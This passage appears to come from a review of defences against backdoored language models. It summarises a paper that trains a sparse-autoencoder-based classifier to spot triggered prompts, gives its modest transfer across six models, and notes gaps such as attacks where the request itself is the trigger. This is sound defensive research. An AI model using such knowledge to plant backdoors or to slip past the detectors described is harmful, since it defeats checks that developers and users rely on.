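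In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that different backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and chose the ten features that changed most in a model with a backdoor for harmful requests. They trained a classifier on these features to distinguish prompts with the trigger from the same prompts without it, then applied the classifier unchanged to other backdoors.

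The classifier's average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models tested. These averages seem to include the backdoor used to train the classifier, and without it, the range is 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier therefore transfers somewhat to other backdoors, but not reliably.

It also solves a different problem from Lelle's detector, which distinguishes poisoned models from clean ones. It distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones, so it might help a company monitor the prompts its users send, but a defender inspecting a model before release would still need to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attacks like the one on poems, where the request itself is the trigger and removing it would leave no task.
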